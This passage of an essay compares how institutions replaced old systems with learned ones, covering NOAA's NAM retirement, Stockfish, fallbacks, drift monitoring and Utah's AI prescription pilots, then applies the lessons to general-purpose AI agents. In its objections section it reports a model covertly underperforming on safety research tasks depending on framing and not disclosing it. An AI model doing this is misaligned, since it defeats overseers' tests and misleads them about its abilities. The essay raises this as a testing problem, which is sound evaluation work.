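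By 2025 NOAA's evaluators judged RRFS comparable to the existing high-resolution models for most variables, but it still forecast too much rain in heavy downpours and exaggerated low cloud and poor visibility. In an annual spring experiment, forecasters also rated the old and new ensembles from 1 to 10 without knowing which was which. In 2026 the new ensemble scored 5.89 against the old one's 6.21 in one comparison, and 6.23 against 6.22 in another. These results suggest that the new system is about as good as the old one rather than better, and that a particular group of users could still be worse off with it.

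The date moved repeatedly:

| Date of the plan | Planned switch |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Early 2025 |
| June 2025 | Early 2026 |
| May 2026 | 31 August 2026 |
| July 2026 | 6 October 2026 |
| Later in 2026 | 14 October, then 3 November 2026 |

The first date comes from Carley and colleagues and the second from the National Weather Service's *Soliciting Comments on Proposed Discontinuation of the North American Mesoscale (NAM) model* (2025), which opened a month of public comment. The agency announced the August date in *Termination of the NAM, SREF, HREF, HiresW, and NAM MOS* (2026) and issued the October date as an update. *NOAA North American Mesoscale Forecast System (NAM)*, on the Registry of Open Data on AWS, listed 14 October. TheRadarGuy recorded the last postponement in *Upcoming US Model Changes*, a forum thread on the weather site Windy.

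NOAA switched the NAM off at 1200 UTC on 3 November 2026, nine weeks after the date in the May notice and more than a year and a half after the 2023 target. Developers used some of the delay to fix two faults from the 2025 evaluation. The model had made the Great Salt Lake too big and desert air too moist, and the moisture error matters for forecasting wildfires. Under the May notice, the switch was to wait for the next quiet weekday if dangerous weather was under way or expected.

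### What users objected to and what they lost

At a public webinar in June, one user complained about losing the NAM "cold turkey". The user argued that forecasters had spent decades learning to allow for its flaws and needed at least one storm and snow season with both models. The National Weather Service replied, according to its *Webinar Notes* (2026), that it lacked the computing power and bandwidth to run and distribute both, and that prototype RRFS data had been public for over a year. It promised only a stability test of at least 30 days.

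The delays gave users more than that. TheRadarGuy reported that the official test feed began on 12 August, so users had almost 12 weeks to compare the final version of RRFS with the NAM. But those weeks fell in late summer and autumn, and some forecasters were most worried about winter weather. In *cold-air damming*, the Appalachians trap a shallow layer of cold air on their eastern side, and rain falling into it can freeze on roads and power lines. The National Weather Service retired the NAM just before winter, although it acknowledged that the NAM handled cold-air damming well, that nobody had comprehensively assessed RRFS on it, and that RRFS was probably worse.

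People outside the agency disagreed. In *NAM Proposed Termination*, a discussion among storm chasers and forecasters, one participant welcomed the retirement because the NAM did poorly beyond about 36 hours and had never handled tropical cyclones correctly. Another had given up on RRFS because it kept predicting too many storms, and ranked the NAM's detailed version among the best for winter weather. Both could be right, because a model that is worse on average can still be the best tool for freezing rain.

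Some of the losses had little to do with forecast skill. Pilots had long used coded text tables of winds and temperatures at different heights to work out flight times, fuel and cruising altitudes (Ryan, *NWS Discontinues Traditional Winds Aloft Forecast Tables*, 2026). The tables for the contiguous United States, Alaska and Hawaii used NAM data, so they ended when the NAM did (AIN, *NWS Retired Text-Based Winds and Temperatures Aloft Tables for U.S. Nov 3*, 2026). The Aviation Weather Center now directs pilots to an interactive map with finer detail and more frequent updates. The map probably gives a better forecast, but pilots who used the old tables have to change their routines, and programs that read them have to be updated. The May notice listed pages of discontinued files and codes but did not mention these tables.

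Other users lost the NAM's statistically corrected forecasts for individual weather stations. The agency recommended a blend of many models instead, though one user objected that a blend hides what each model predicted. The agency also could not afford to supply enough RRFS data to developers who wanted to train machine learning models on it. NOAA had also planned to take down its public charts of the old regional models' accuracy, and it has no plans for a public archive of RRFS forecasts. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to check later whether the switch was a good one.

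RRFS gave users forecasts for all of North America on a 3 km grid, and its ensemble forecasts run to 60 hours, 12 more than the old ensemble's. NOAA overstated the range when it announced that RRFS forecasts reach seven days ahead. Pyle puts it at 84 hours, or three and a half days.

NOAA would find it hard to return to the NAM, because the model's code is available only on request, without support, and the agency has already assigned the freed computing power to other work. HRRR is the practical fallback for short-range storm forecasts. NOAA has frozen HRRR's development and may retire it as soon as 2028, when the agency hopes to have a version of RRFS with a new core. To replace HRRR, RRFS will have to do at least as well overall, but the National Weather Service has set no single benchmark, which leaves its managers a lot of discretion. They will also have to account for HRRRCast, NOAA's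 experimental learned model for small-scale weather, which now depends on HRRR's data to start its forecasts.

### How Stockfish dropped its hand-written rules

The chess program Stockfish has completely retired its handwritten scoring rules, a step no major weather service has attempted with its global model. A chess engine searches through possible moves and gives each resulting position a score. For years, Stockfish's volunteer developers wrote the scoring rules by hand, with points for extra pieces, a safe king or well-placed pawns. In August 2020 they added a small neural network to do the scoring, and the program became much stronger. At first they kept the old rules for positions in which one side was far ahead, where speed mattered more than precision.

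Stockfish's developers test nearly every change by having the new version play the old one on volunteers' computers. They use a *sequential probability ratio test*, which lets them check the results as games come in without raising the risk of a false pass. Before the match, they choose two hypotheses about the difference in strength. When testing whether they can safely remove some code, these have typically been a loss of 1.75 Elo points (*H₀*) and a gain of 0.25 (*H₁*). Elo is the chess rating scale, and a difference of 2 points changes the expected score from 50% to about 50.3%. After each batch of games, the computer updates:

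LLR = Σ ln [ P(result | H₁) / P(result | H₀) ]

The total rises when results fit *H₁* better and falls when they fit *H₀* better. With a 5% risk of error in each direction, the limits are:

ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ +2.94 and ln(0.05 / 0.95) ≈ −2.94

The change passes if the total reaches the upper limit and fails if it reaches the lower one. Otherwise, the match continues. If half the games are drawn and one of the two hypotheses is true, the test takes about 80,000 games on average, compared with about 163,000 for a fixed-length match with the same error rates. In practice, the developers need fewer games because they play each opening twice with the colours swapped.

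The developers played matches of fixed length to measure how much weaker the program would be without the old scoring rules. In 100,000 fast games, the version without the rules won 24,916 and lost 25,592, a loss of about 2.4 Elo points with a margin of error of 1.1. In slower games the loss was about 1.7 points. The developers still removed the rules in July 2023, because they judged the loss small enough to accept in exchange for deleting about a quarter of the program's code, which they no longer wanted to maintain. A later release used a second, smaller network for lopsided positions.

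Stockfish's first networks learned from positions that the older, rule-based version had scored, so the old rules helped to create their replacement. By 2023 the developers could also train on games played by Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network.

Few institutions can decide so easily. A chess engine has one goal, the rules of chess never change, and a lost test game harms nobody. The developers could play 100,000 games quickly, whereas a weather service comparing two forecasts a day would need 137 years to make as many comparisons. The developers could also restore the deleted code from the project's history within minutes, and anyone who preferred an older version could keep using it.

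### Other replacements and two reversals

Machine translation went through the same change earlier. Google used hand-written rules from the company Systran for most languages until 2007, when it switched to its own statistical system trained on translated texts. In 2016 it began replacing that system with neural networks. Google could ask people to rate the old and new systems' translations of the same sentences, and most users could tolerate an awkward sentence.

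In early 2024 Tesla released version 12 of its driver assistance system and announced that a neural network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving in cities. Tesla retired the older software in stages, keeping it for motorways for much of that year. The company did not publish a controlled comparison of the old and new versions. It relied on drivers as a fallback, requiring them to supervise the car and take over when necessary.

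Some institutions have gone back to an older method easily because it was still in use. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a learned system that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the system was raising too many false alarms. Clinicians could still watch for sepsis themselves. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from internet searches, badly overestimated the 2012–13 season, and Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. US health officials had never stopped collecting reports from doctors.

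### What a fallback is worth

Suppose, with invented figures, that a weather service would pay 20 million a year to keep its old system ready, and that an outage of the new system with no fallback would cost the country 2 billion. Keeping the fallback pays if the yearly chance *p* of needing it satisfies:

p × 2,000 million > 20 million, so p > 1%

This assumes that the fallback always works when the new system fails. Let *s* be the share of outages whose cause also stops the fallback, and *r* the chance that staff can use it successfully in the remaining cases. With *K* for the yearly cost and *L* for the loss, the condition becomes:

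p > K / (L × (1 − s) × r)

The last column uses the 69% from the earlier example of a reliable backup with poorly practised staff.

| Outages that also stop the fallback | Break-even chance if it otherwise always works | Break-even chance if it otherwise works 69% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 2% | 2.9% |
| 80% | 5% | 7.2% |
| 95% | 20% | 29% |

In weather forecasting, a learned model and a physics-based one are likely to share causes of failure. If both start from the same analysis, losing that analysis stops both, however different their code is. A power cut or cyberattack can also stop both if they run in the same computer centre. A weather service with this problem may get more protection from an agreement to use another country's forecasts than from keeping its own old model.

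The shared analysis also reduces the savings from switching off the old forecast. If 15 of the 20 million is spent on an analysis that the learned model needs anyway, switching it off saves only 5 million. The break-even chance then falls to 0.25% when no causes are shared, and to 1.25% when 80% are.

A service can't measure such small chances from experience alone. By the 3/n rule, it would need 300 years without an outage to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of one is below 1%. Instead, it has to estimate the chance by listing possible causes and working out which would stop both systems.

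Storing the old system and restarting it only after a long failure is cheaper than keeping it ready to start the same day, but it can be worth much less. Suppose storage costs 5 million a year, and a restart takes so long that it prevents only a fifth of the loss. If the yearly chance of an independent failure is 3%, the stored system saves an average of 12 million a year, for a net gain of 7 million. The ready system saves 60 million, for a net gain of 40 million.

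Old code that nobody maintains can also be dangerous. In August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on all but one of its servers. On the server it missed, a reused setting activated a trading function the firm had stopped using years earlier. Knight lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. An institution should either test its fallback regularly or remove it from live machines.

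### Watching for drift and deciding when to return

A learned system can get worse without anyone changing it, because its inputs or surroundings have changed. This is called *drift*, and it happened to GraphCast when ECMWF's new analysis made its forecasts worse. Running the old system helps detect drift even when nobody uses its forecasts. If both systems do badly in the same week, the weather was probably hard to predict, but if only the learned one does, something may be wrong with it. Once the old system is retired, another centre's forecast can serve as the comparison.

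One bad week proves little, so the monitor should add up evidence over time. Let *d* be the week's excess error compared with the reference forecast, measured in standard deviations from its usual value. A common method, the cumulative sum, keeps a running total:

C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + d(t) − 0.5)

The total tends to fall back towards zero in an ordinary week and rises over a run of bad weeks. If the alarm sounds when *C* passes 5, and weekly results are nearly independent, there will be a false alarm about once every 18 years. A lasting rise of one standard deviation will trigger the alarm after about ten weeks.

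Ten weeks is too long to wait to detect some failures, and a bank may need a year or more to learn whether borrowers will repay their loans. Monitoring the inputs gives an earlier warning. A bank can check whether its applicants' incomes or ages have shifted, and a weather service can check whether a satellite has stopped sending data. But inputs can change without harming the output, so a change is only a reason to run tests.

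Staff under pressure may argue about whether a failure is bad enough to justify going back. An institution can avoid much of that by agreeing on the triggers before it switches. A weather service might use these:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| No forecast by the deadline, or a physically impossible value | The duty forecaster issues the fallback's forecast that day |
| A change in the analysis that developers have not tested with the learned system | The fallback takes over until the learned system passes the test |
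| A drift alarm | Developers investigate, and the fallback takes over if they find no harmless explanation within a week |
| One missed dangerous event that the fallback predicted | Experts review the case, with no automatic return |

The last response is deliberately cautious because the system that is better overall will sometimes miss an event that the other one catches, and switching after every miss could leave users with the worse system. The learned system should also have to pass a stricter test to return than the one it failed when it was withdrawn. Otherwise the service might switch back and forth every few weeks. Staff should practise the change on a quiet day, with users receiving the fallback's output, because a fallback that runs without errors may still produce files that users' software can't read.

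### Whether US law would keep the physics models running

Congress has considered limiting NOAA's freedom to drop physics-based modelling. The Senate's *TAME Extreme Weather and Wildfires Act* (Bill Sponsor, 2025) would require NOAA to build training datasets for learned weather models and allow it to develop a global one. Under the amended text, NOAA "shall continue to support and advance" its work on observations, data assimilation and physics-based modelling.

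That wording would make it hard for NOAA to abandon physics-based modelling altogether. It would not protect any particular model, since it does not name the GFS, require a daily physics-based forecast or set a minimum level of spending. NOAA could probably retire the GFS and still comply by continuing to develop other physics-based models. The bill would also have NOAA support a common method for comparing physics-based and machine-learning models against past observations, which would help NOAA set a test for retiring a model.

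The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by voice vote in April 2025, according to its report, *Transformational Artificial Intelligence to Modernize the Economy Against Extreme Weather and Wildfires* (2025). When the committee sent the report to the full Senate that October, neither chamber had passed the bill, and the House version was still in committee. The amended bill authorises $105 million for 2026 and $25 million a year from 2027 to 2030, about a third of the original amounts, and Congress would still have to provide the money separately. An earlier version, introduced in 2024, lapsed when that Congress ended, and this one will lapse in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

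## What decisions about general-purpose AI can borrow

A weather model only forecasts the weather, so a weather service knows what to test. A *general-purpose AI agent* is harder to test because its users decide what it does. It is a language model connected to tools such as email, databases and a web browser. A user types a goal, and the agent works through the steps. A city council could use one agent to answer residents' letters, check planning applications and write a report on bus routes.

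The council also has less to fall back on than a weather service, which can keep its old code and run it again if the new model fails. The agent would usually take over from staff who follow a written procedure, and the council can't keep those staff in reserve the same way.

### Five conditions behind the earlier procedures

The procedures for weather models, imaging software and aircraft rely on five conditions. People can check outcomes soon enough to learn from them. The task stays fixed. The tested version stays in service long enough for its test results to matter. Someone with no stake in the result scores the tests. A fallback works if the new system fails.

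| Condition | Weather forecasting | Medical imaging | Aviation | General-purpose agent in an office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes arrive soon and people can check them | Yes, within hours or days | Partly: a missed cancer may take two years to appear | Partly: the worst failures are too rare to count | For some tasks, such as code with automatic tests, but rarely for advice |
| The task stays fixed | Yes | Yes: the indications for use define it | Yes: the requirements define it | No: users keep inventing new tasks |
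| The version stays stable | Mostly, for six months or more | Mostly: significant changes need permission | Yes: developers freeze it | Often not: the supplier may replace it within months |
| An independent party scores it | Mostly: weather stations and outside centres | Partly: companies run most tests before sale | Partly: manufacturers test and regulators review | Seldom: the supplier or the team that bought it usually does |
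| A fallback works | Yes, though it often needs the same analysis | Yes: the radiologist | Yes: older systems and the crew | At first, until the staff leave |

No field meets all five conditions, and regulators have made up for a missing one by being stricter about the others. Aviation regulators can't count failures that should happen once in a billion hours, so they insist on a fixed task and a frozen version, and keep learned components away from the most dangerous functions. An office that gives an agent every kind of work at once may have no other condition it can tighten to compensate for a missing one.

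The last column depends heavily on the task. When an agent repairs a program that has good automatic tests, the test results arrive within minutes, sooner than a weather model's forecast can be checked. When an agent drafts advice on housing policy, the office may never find out whether the advice was right. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these two kinds of task. An office should therefore judge an agent's readiness task by task, because a general verdict will be wrong for many tasks.

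The UK government had trouble measuring the results when it gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months in late 2024. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial and found no robust evidence that the time savings had made its staff more productive. The 26-minute figure is based on users' impressions, which no weather service would accept as a measure of forecast skill.

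### How Utah's acne pilot works

Utah's pilot of AI acne prescriptions is a good model because it loosens human control in steps. A state office can suspend particular state rules for a company for a limited time, and the Utah Department of Commerce says the aim is to collect data in a controlled 12-month test before any permanent policy change. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that the state approved a system from Nolla Health. An earlier pilot with Doctronic covered only prescription renewals.

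*Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes a system for adults, who answer a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. The system estimates how severe the acne is and chooses from a list of preapproved creams and other topical treatments. It can't prescribe pills, and it refers severe cases to a doctor. The design is workable largely because the system is far narrower than a general-purpose agent.

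The company's own account, quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), gives three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians must approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards | 8 weeks |
| 3 | All later patients | A physician reviews a sample, plus every side effect and every case passed to a doctor | None stated |

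To move to the next stage, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Accounts of the later reviews differ. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) and Becker's Hospital Review describe weekly reviews of a sample of prescriptions in the third stage, but ABC News quotes the company as promising a review of 10% of prescriptions each month.

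### What 100 or 500 patients can show

If physicians find no serious error in the first 100 cases, the 3/n rule still allows a true rate of about 3%. The same rule shows how slowly confidence grows:

| Cases without a serious error | Rate still possible | Serious errors that rate would mean in 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |

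For acne creams, 0.6% may be acceptable, since few mistakes would do lasting damage, but it would be terrible for a system that prescribed blood thinners. Utah requires more checked cases and higher agreement for riskier drugs. In Legion's pilot of AI renewals for some psychiatric drugs, clinicians check the first 250 requests in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. The pass marks are more than 98% agreement and then 99%.

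The rule on adverse events is a weak test of the system in the first stage, because two physicians check each prescription and should stop a dangerous cream before it causes harm. A clean record therefore reflects the physicians' skill as well as the system's. The agreement rate is a better test at this stage, but 100 cases measure it imprecisely. A system that physicians would disagree with 8% of the time in the long run still has an 18% chance of reaching the 95% mark.

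Four weeks is also a short time to test acne treatments, which often take two or three months to work. The first stage can therefore show whether physicians approve of the prescriptions, but little about whether patients get better.

### The trouble with counting agreement

The agreement rate in Doctronic's renewal pilot depends on how agreement is defined. In the pilot's first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first physician did not approve a renewal, a second one reviewed it. Counting a case as agreement if either physician approved raises the figure to 97%.

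By the acne pilot's standard of 95%, a system with these results would fail under the first definition and pass under the second. The second definition also favors the system, because a second physician reviewed only the cases the first physician had questioned. That review could raise the score but not lower it.

The second physician usually sided with the system, which suggests that doctors often disagree with each other. A fairer test would measure whether a physician agrees with the system about as often as with another physician, with a non-inferiority margin set in advance. Nolla's first stage could supply the data, since two physicians review every case. One of them should choose a treatment before seeing the system's choice, or both may go along with it.

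Disagreements also differ in importance. Choosing a slightly stronger cream matters much less than treating a skin cancer as a pimple. Doctronic graded the disagreements in the renewal pilot by risk, and after about three months it had rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office admitted it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

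Doctronic's own physicians did the scoring, although the state has since begun an independent review. After physicians judged 31% of the system's refusals too cautious, the company said it could adjust the system to approve more renewals. That change may be sensible, but it would create a new version of the system, and the count of safe cases should restart from zero.

### Sampling, stopping and changing the pilot

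The third stage of the acne pilot is the closest to what an office would do with an agent. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and 10 are seriously wrong. A physician who reviews a random 10% has about a 35% chance of missing all 10. At 50 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample is five, which reveals almost nothing. A fixed number of reviews works better than a fixed percentage. Finding no serious errors in 300 random reviews would rule out an error rate above about 1%, whether the system had issued 500 prescriptions or 50,000.

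Approving an AI for one kind of case shouldn't automatically approve it for all the others. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* explains that in the renewal pilot, physicians must review 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can act alone on that class. This prevents thousands of easy renewals for one condition from hiding mistakes in another.

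The acne contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bars the company from offering services outside its written plan and requires all parties to sign any amendment. The company can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs. State-vetted outside auditors can receive patient data without names to check the results. An office buying an agent could copy all of these terms.

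In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the renewal pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it was running. The state refused. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that a physician still reviewed every decision and that the state could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. That answer was good for the first stage, but it will be weaker once physicians review only a sample of decisions. The state should also have consulted the board, which has expertise in prescribing, before the launch.

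Utah can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether the acne system is a medical device that needs FDA review. An agency that borrows the design should settle such questions before enrolling patients.

### Government rules on adopting AI

Several of these procedures already appear in rules for civil servants. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The UK relies more on guidance, chiefly the *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025), and on a transparency standard that requires central departments to publish records of certain algorithmic tools.

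| Procedure | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Agencies must complete one before using high-impact AI, including comments from a reviewer who did not help develop it | Data protection law requires an assessment when the use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk |
| Test or pilot | Agencies must test before deployment, but small, time-limited pilots can be exempt from the minimum practices | The playbook recommends testing before and after launch |
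| Monitoring | Agencies must watch for falling performance and harm | The playbook advises teams to watch for drift and errors |
| Power to stop | An agency must stop a high-impact use that does not meet the practices, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver | The playbook tells teams to know how to shut a system down securely |

The US exemption for federal pilots takes the opposite approach to Utah's, where supervision is greatest during the pilot and the company must earn any reduction. A federal pilot may have fewer safeguards than the finished system, although the agency must track it centrally and apply the usual practices where practicable. The exemption makes it easier to try things out, but an agency that skips monitoring during a pilot loses the evidence the pilot was supposed to produce.

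The category of high-impact AI will be hard to apply to agents. Suppose an agent summarises a disability claim and a caseworker decides the claim after reading only the summary. The caseworker formally makes the decision, but a diagnosis missing from the summary could lead to a denial. An agency could reasonably call the summary a principal basis for the decision, which would make the agent high-impact, but it could just as easily persuade itself that the summary is not.

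Neither government sets a general limit on how much worse the new process may be than the old one, or requires an agency to keep running the old process for comparison. Those two parts of the weather services' procedure would most help an agency notice a bad replacement.

### The case for borrowing

Procedures like these are worth borrowing only if institutions can control how they adopt AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think they largely can. A ministry, for example, doesn't have to hand over its casework as soon as a model can do it. The three researchers expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this will limit how fast that transformation happens.

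They don't want institutions to use this power only to avoid change. When clinical trials delay a new drug, they want to know whether the trials could be faster and still safe. The same question applies to the procedures in this field. ECMWF ran its learned model in public for 16 months and NOAA ran its own for seven, so careful adoption doesn't have to take decades.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that adoption in high-stakes fields lags decades behind invention, largely for safety reasons. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. Hospitals could have found this out with little effort by testing the tool on their own patients first.

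The argument is less convincing for ordinary office work than for hospitals. A radiologist can't install a new scanner alone, but any employee with a browser can start using a chatbot, and a software supplier can add an agent to a product the office already owns. An office may therefore be using AI before management has decided to adopt it, so management has to start with an inventory of existing use, approved or not.

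### Three objections and the replies to them

A weather model runs the same calculation on a test day as on any other, but a language model may behave less consistently. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that one of its models did worse on some work depending on how the task was framed, and did not disclose this.

Such behaviour undermines any test that covers only some contexts. Let *w* be the share of an agent's real work that resembles the test, and let *f* be its failure rate on each kind of work:

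overall rate = w × f_tested + (1 − w) × f_untested

If 300 test cases without a failure put *f_tested* below 1%, but a tenth of the real work differs from the test, the overall failure rate could in principle still be as high as 10.9%. More test cases of the same kind would barely lower that figure.

Reviewers can sample the agent's real work at random, with nothing to distinguish the cases under review from any others. Testers can also give the agent pairs of tasks that differ only in their stated purpose and compare the results. Both methods help only if reviewers can recognise poor work. They can run a program to see if it fails, but they will find it much harder to notice that a legal memo omits the best counter-argument.

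Version changes are a more manageable problem. If it takes *T* months to test a version and the supplier replaces it after *V* months, the office can use a fully tested version for this share of its life:

1 − T/V

If testing takes three months (*T*) and a new version replaces the old one every six (*V*), an office can use each version for only half of its life after testing it. If testing takes a year, each version is replaced before the office finishes testing it. Testing can keep up with frequent changes when results come quickly. ECMWF replaced the first AIFS after six months and its successor after another nine, and it could cope because forecasts can be checked within days. Offices can shorten *T* by keeping a fixed set of past cases and running every new version through it overnight. They can lengthen *V* by buying the right to stay on an old version, although they may then have to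 do without security fixes.

The third objection concerns society as a whole. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has reason to keep them fairly content. If AI gradually takes over those roles, people could lose influence without any sudden failure or hostile machine, and might be unable to regain it.

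An agency that replaces its caseworkers with an AI agent can rehire from other agencies if the agent performs poorly, but only while those agencies still employ caseworkers. If 8% of an occupation's trained workers leave it each year and nobody trains newcomers, 43% remain after ten years. Rehiring may therefore look like a sound fallback in each agency's plan but be unavailable if all of them rely on it. Acceptance tests would not catch this problem, since every replacement could pass.

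One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people's influence doesn't rest on their labour alone. Pensioners and children receive a lot from modern states without doing much paid work, because voters and courts protect them. This reply has some force, but Kulveit and colleagues can answer that working people built those protections and still run them. A more practical reply is that governments can slow the replacement or keep people in particular roles, such as judging and policing. But governments would have to notice the change in time, and no single agency could see it from its own records.

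### What transfers and what does not

Some procedures apply to general-purpose AI without change. An office can list who depends on its present process, set its pass mark before seeing results, and keep every output with its date and version. It can write the conditions for stopping into the plan and name the person who decides. It can also test how well its staff do the work unaided before introducing the agent. These steps are as useful for a benefits office as for a weather centre, and they take so little effort that there is little excuse for skipping them.

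Five others transfer with changes:

| Procedure | Why it doesn't fit as it stands | How an office could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance test | The agent has no fixed task | Approve one task at a time, each with its own pass mark |
| Parallel running | Much office work has no outcome to score | Have staff and the agent do the same cases, and let outside reviewers judge both without knowing whose work is whose |
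| Change control plan | The supplier changes the model, not the office | Require notice of new versions by contract, and rerun the tests before switching |
| Monitoring | Behaviour may vary with context | Review a fixed number of random, unmarked cases each month, including refusals |
| Fallback | It consists of people | Keep a team working on real cases, large enough to train others |

Agents are attractive because they can do many jobs, but that makes approving each task separately laborious. An office with 200 kinds of work won't write 200 tests. It can group harmless tasks, such as tidying meeting notes, and focus on those that can cause someone to lose a benefit, a licence or a job. It also has to test risky combinations of tasks, because an agent allowed to read confidential files and send email can leak a file even if it passed a test on each task.

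Other procedures don't transfer at all. Aviation's learning assurance requires data that covers a limited set of conditions, and an agent that accepts any request has no such set. Residents' letters also have no table of right answers like the one for collision avoidance. The FDA's comparison with an earlier product fails because two general-purpose models don't share one intended use. Where a single error could be catastrophic, an office has no substitute for this evidence and should leave the decision with people.

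These procedures also don't fit the decision about how many human posts a country can safely lose, because they all assume that one institution is replacing one system and can reverse its decision. A central government could at least count the trained people left in each essential occupation and require agencies to report before they cut a post that an AI agent has taken over.
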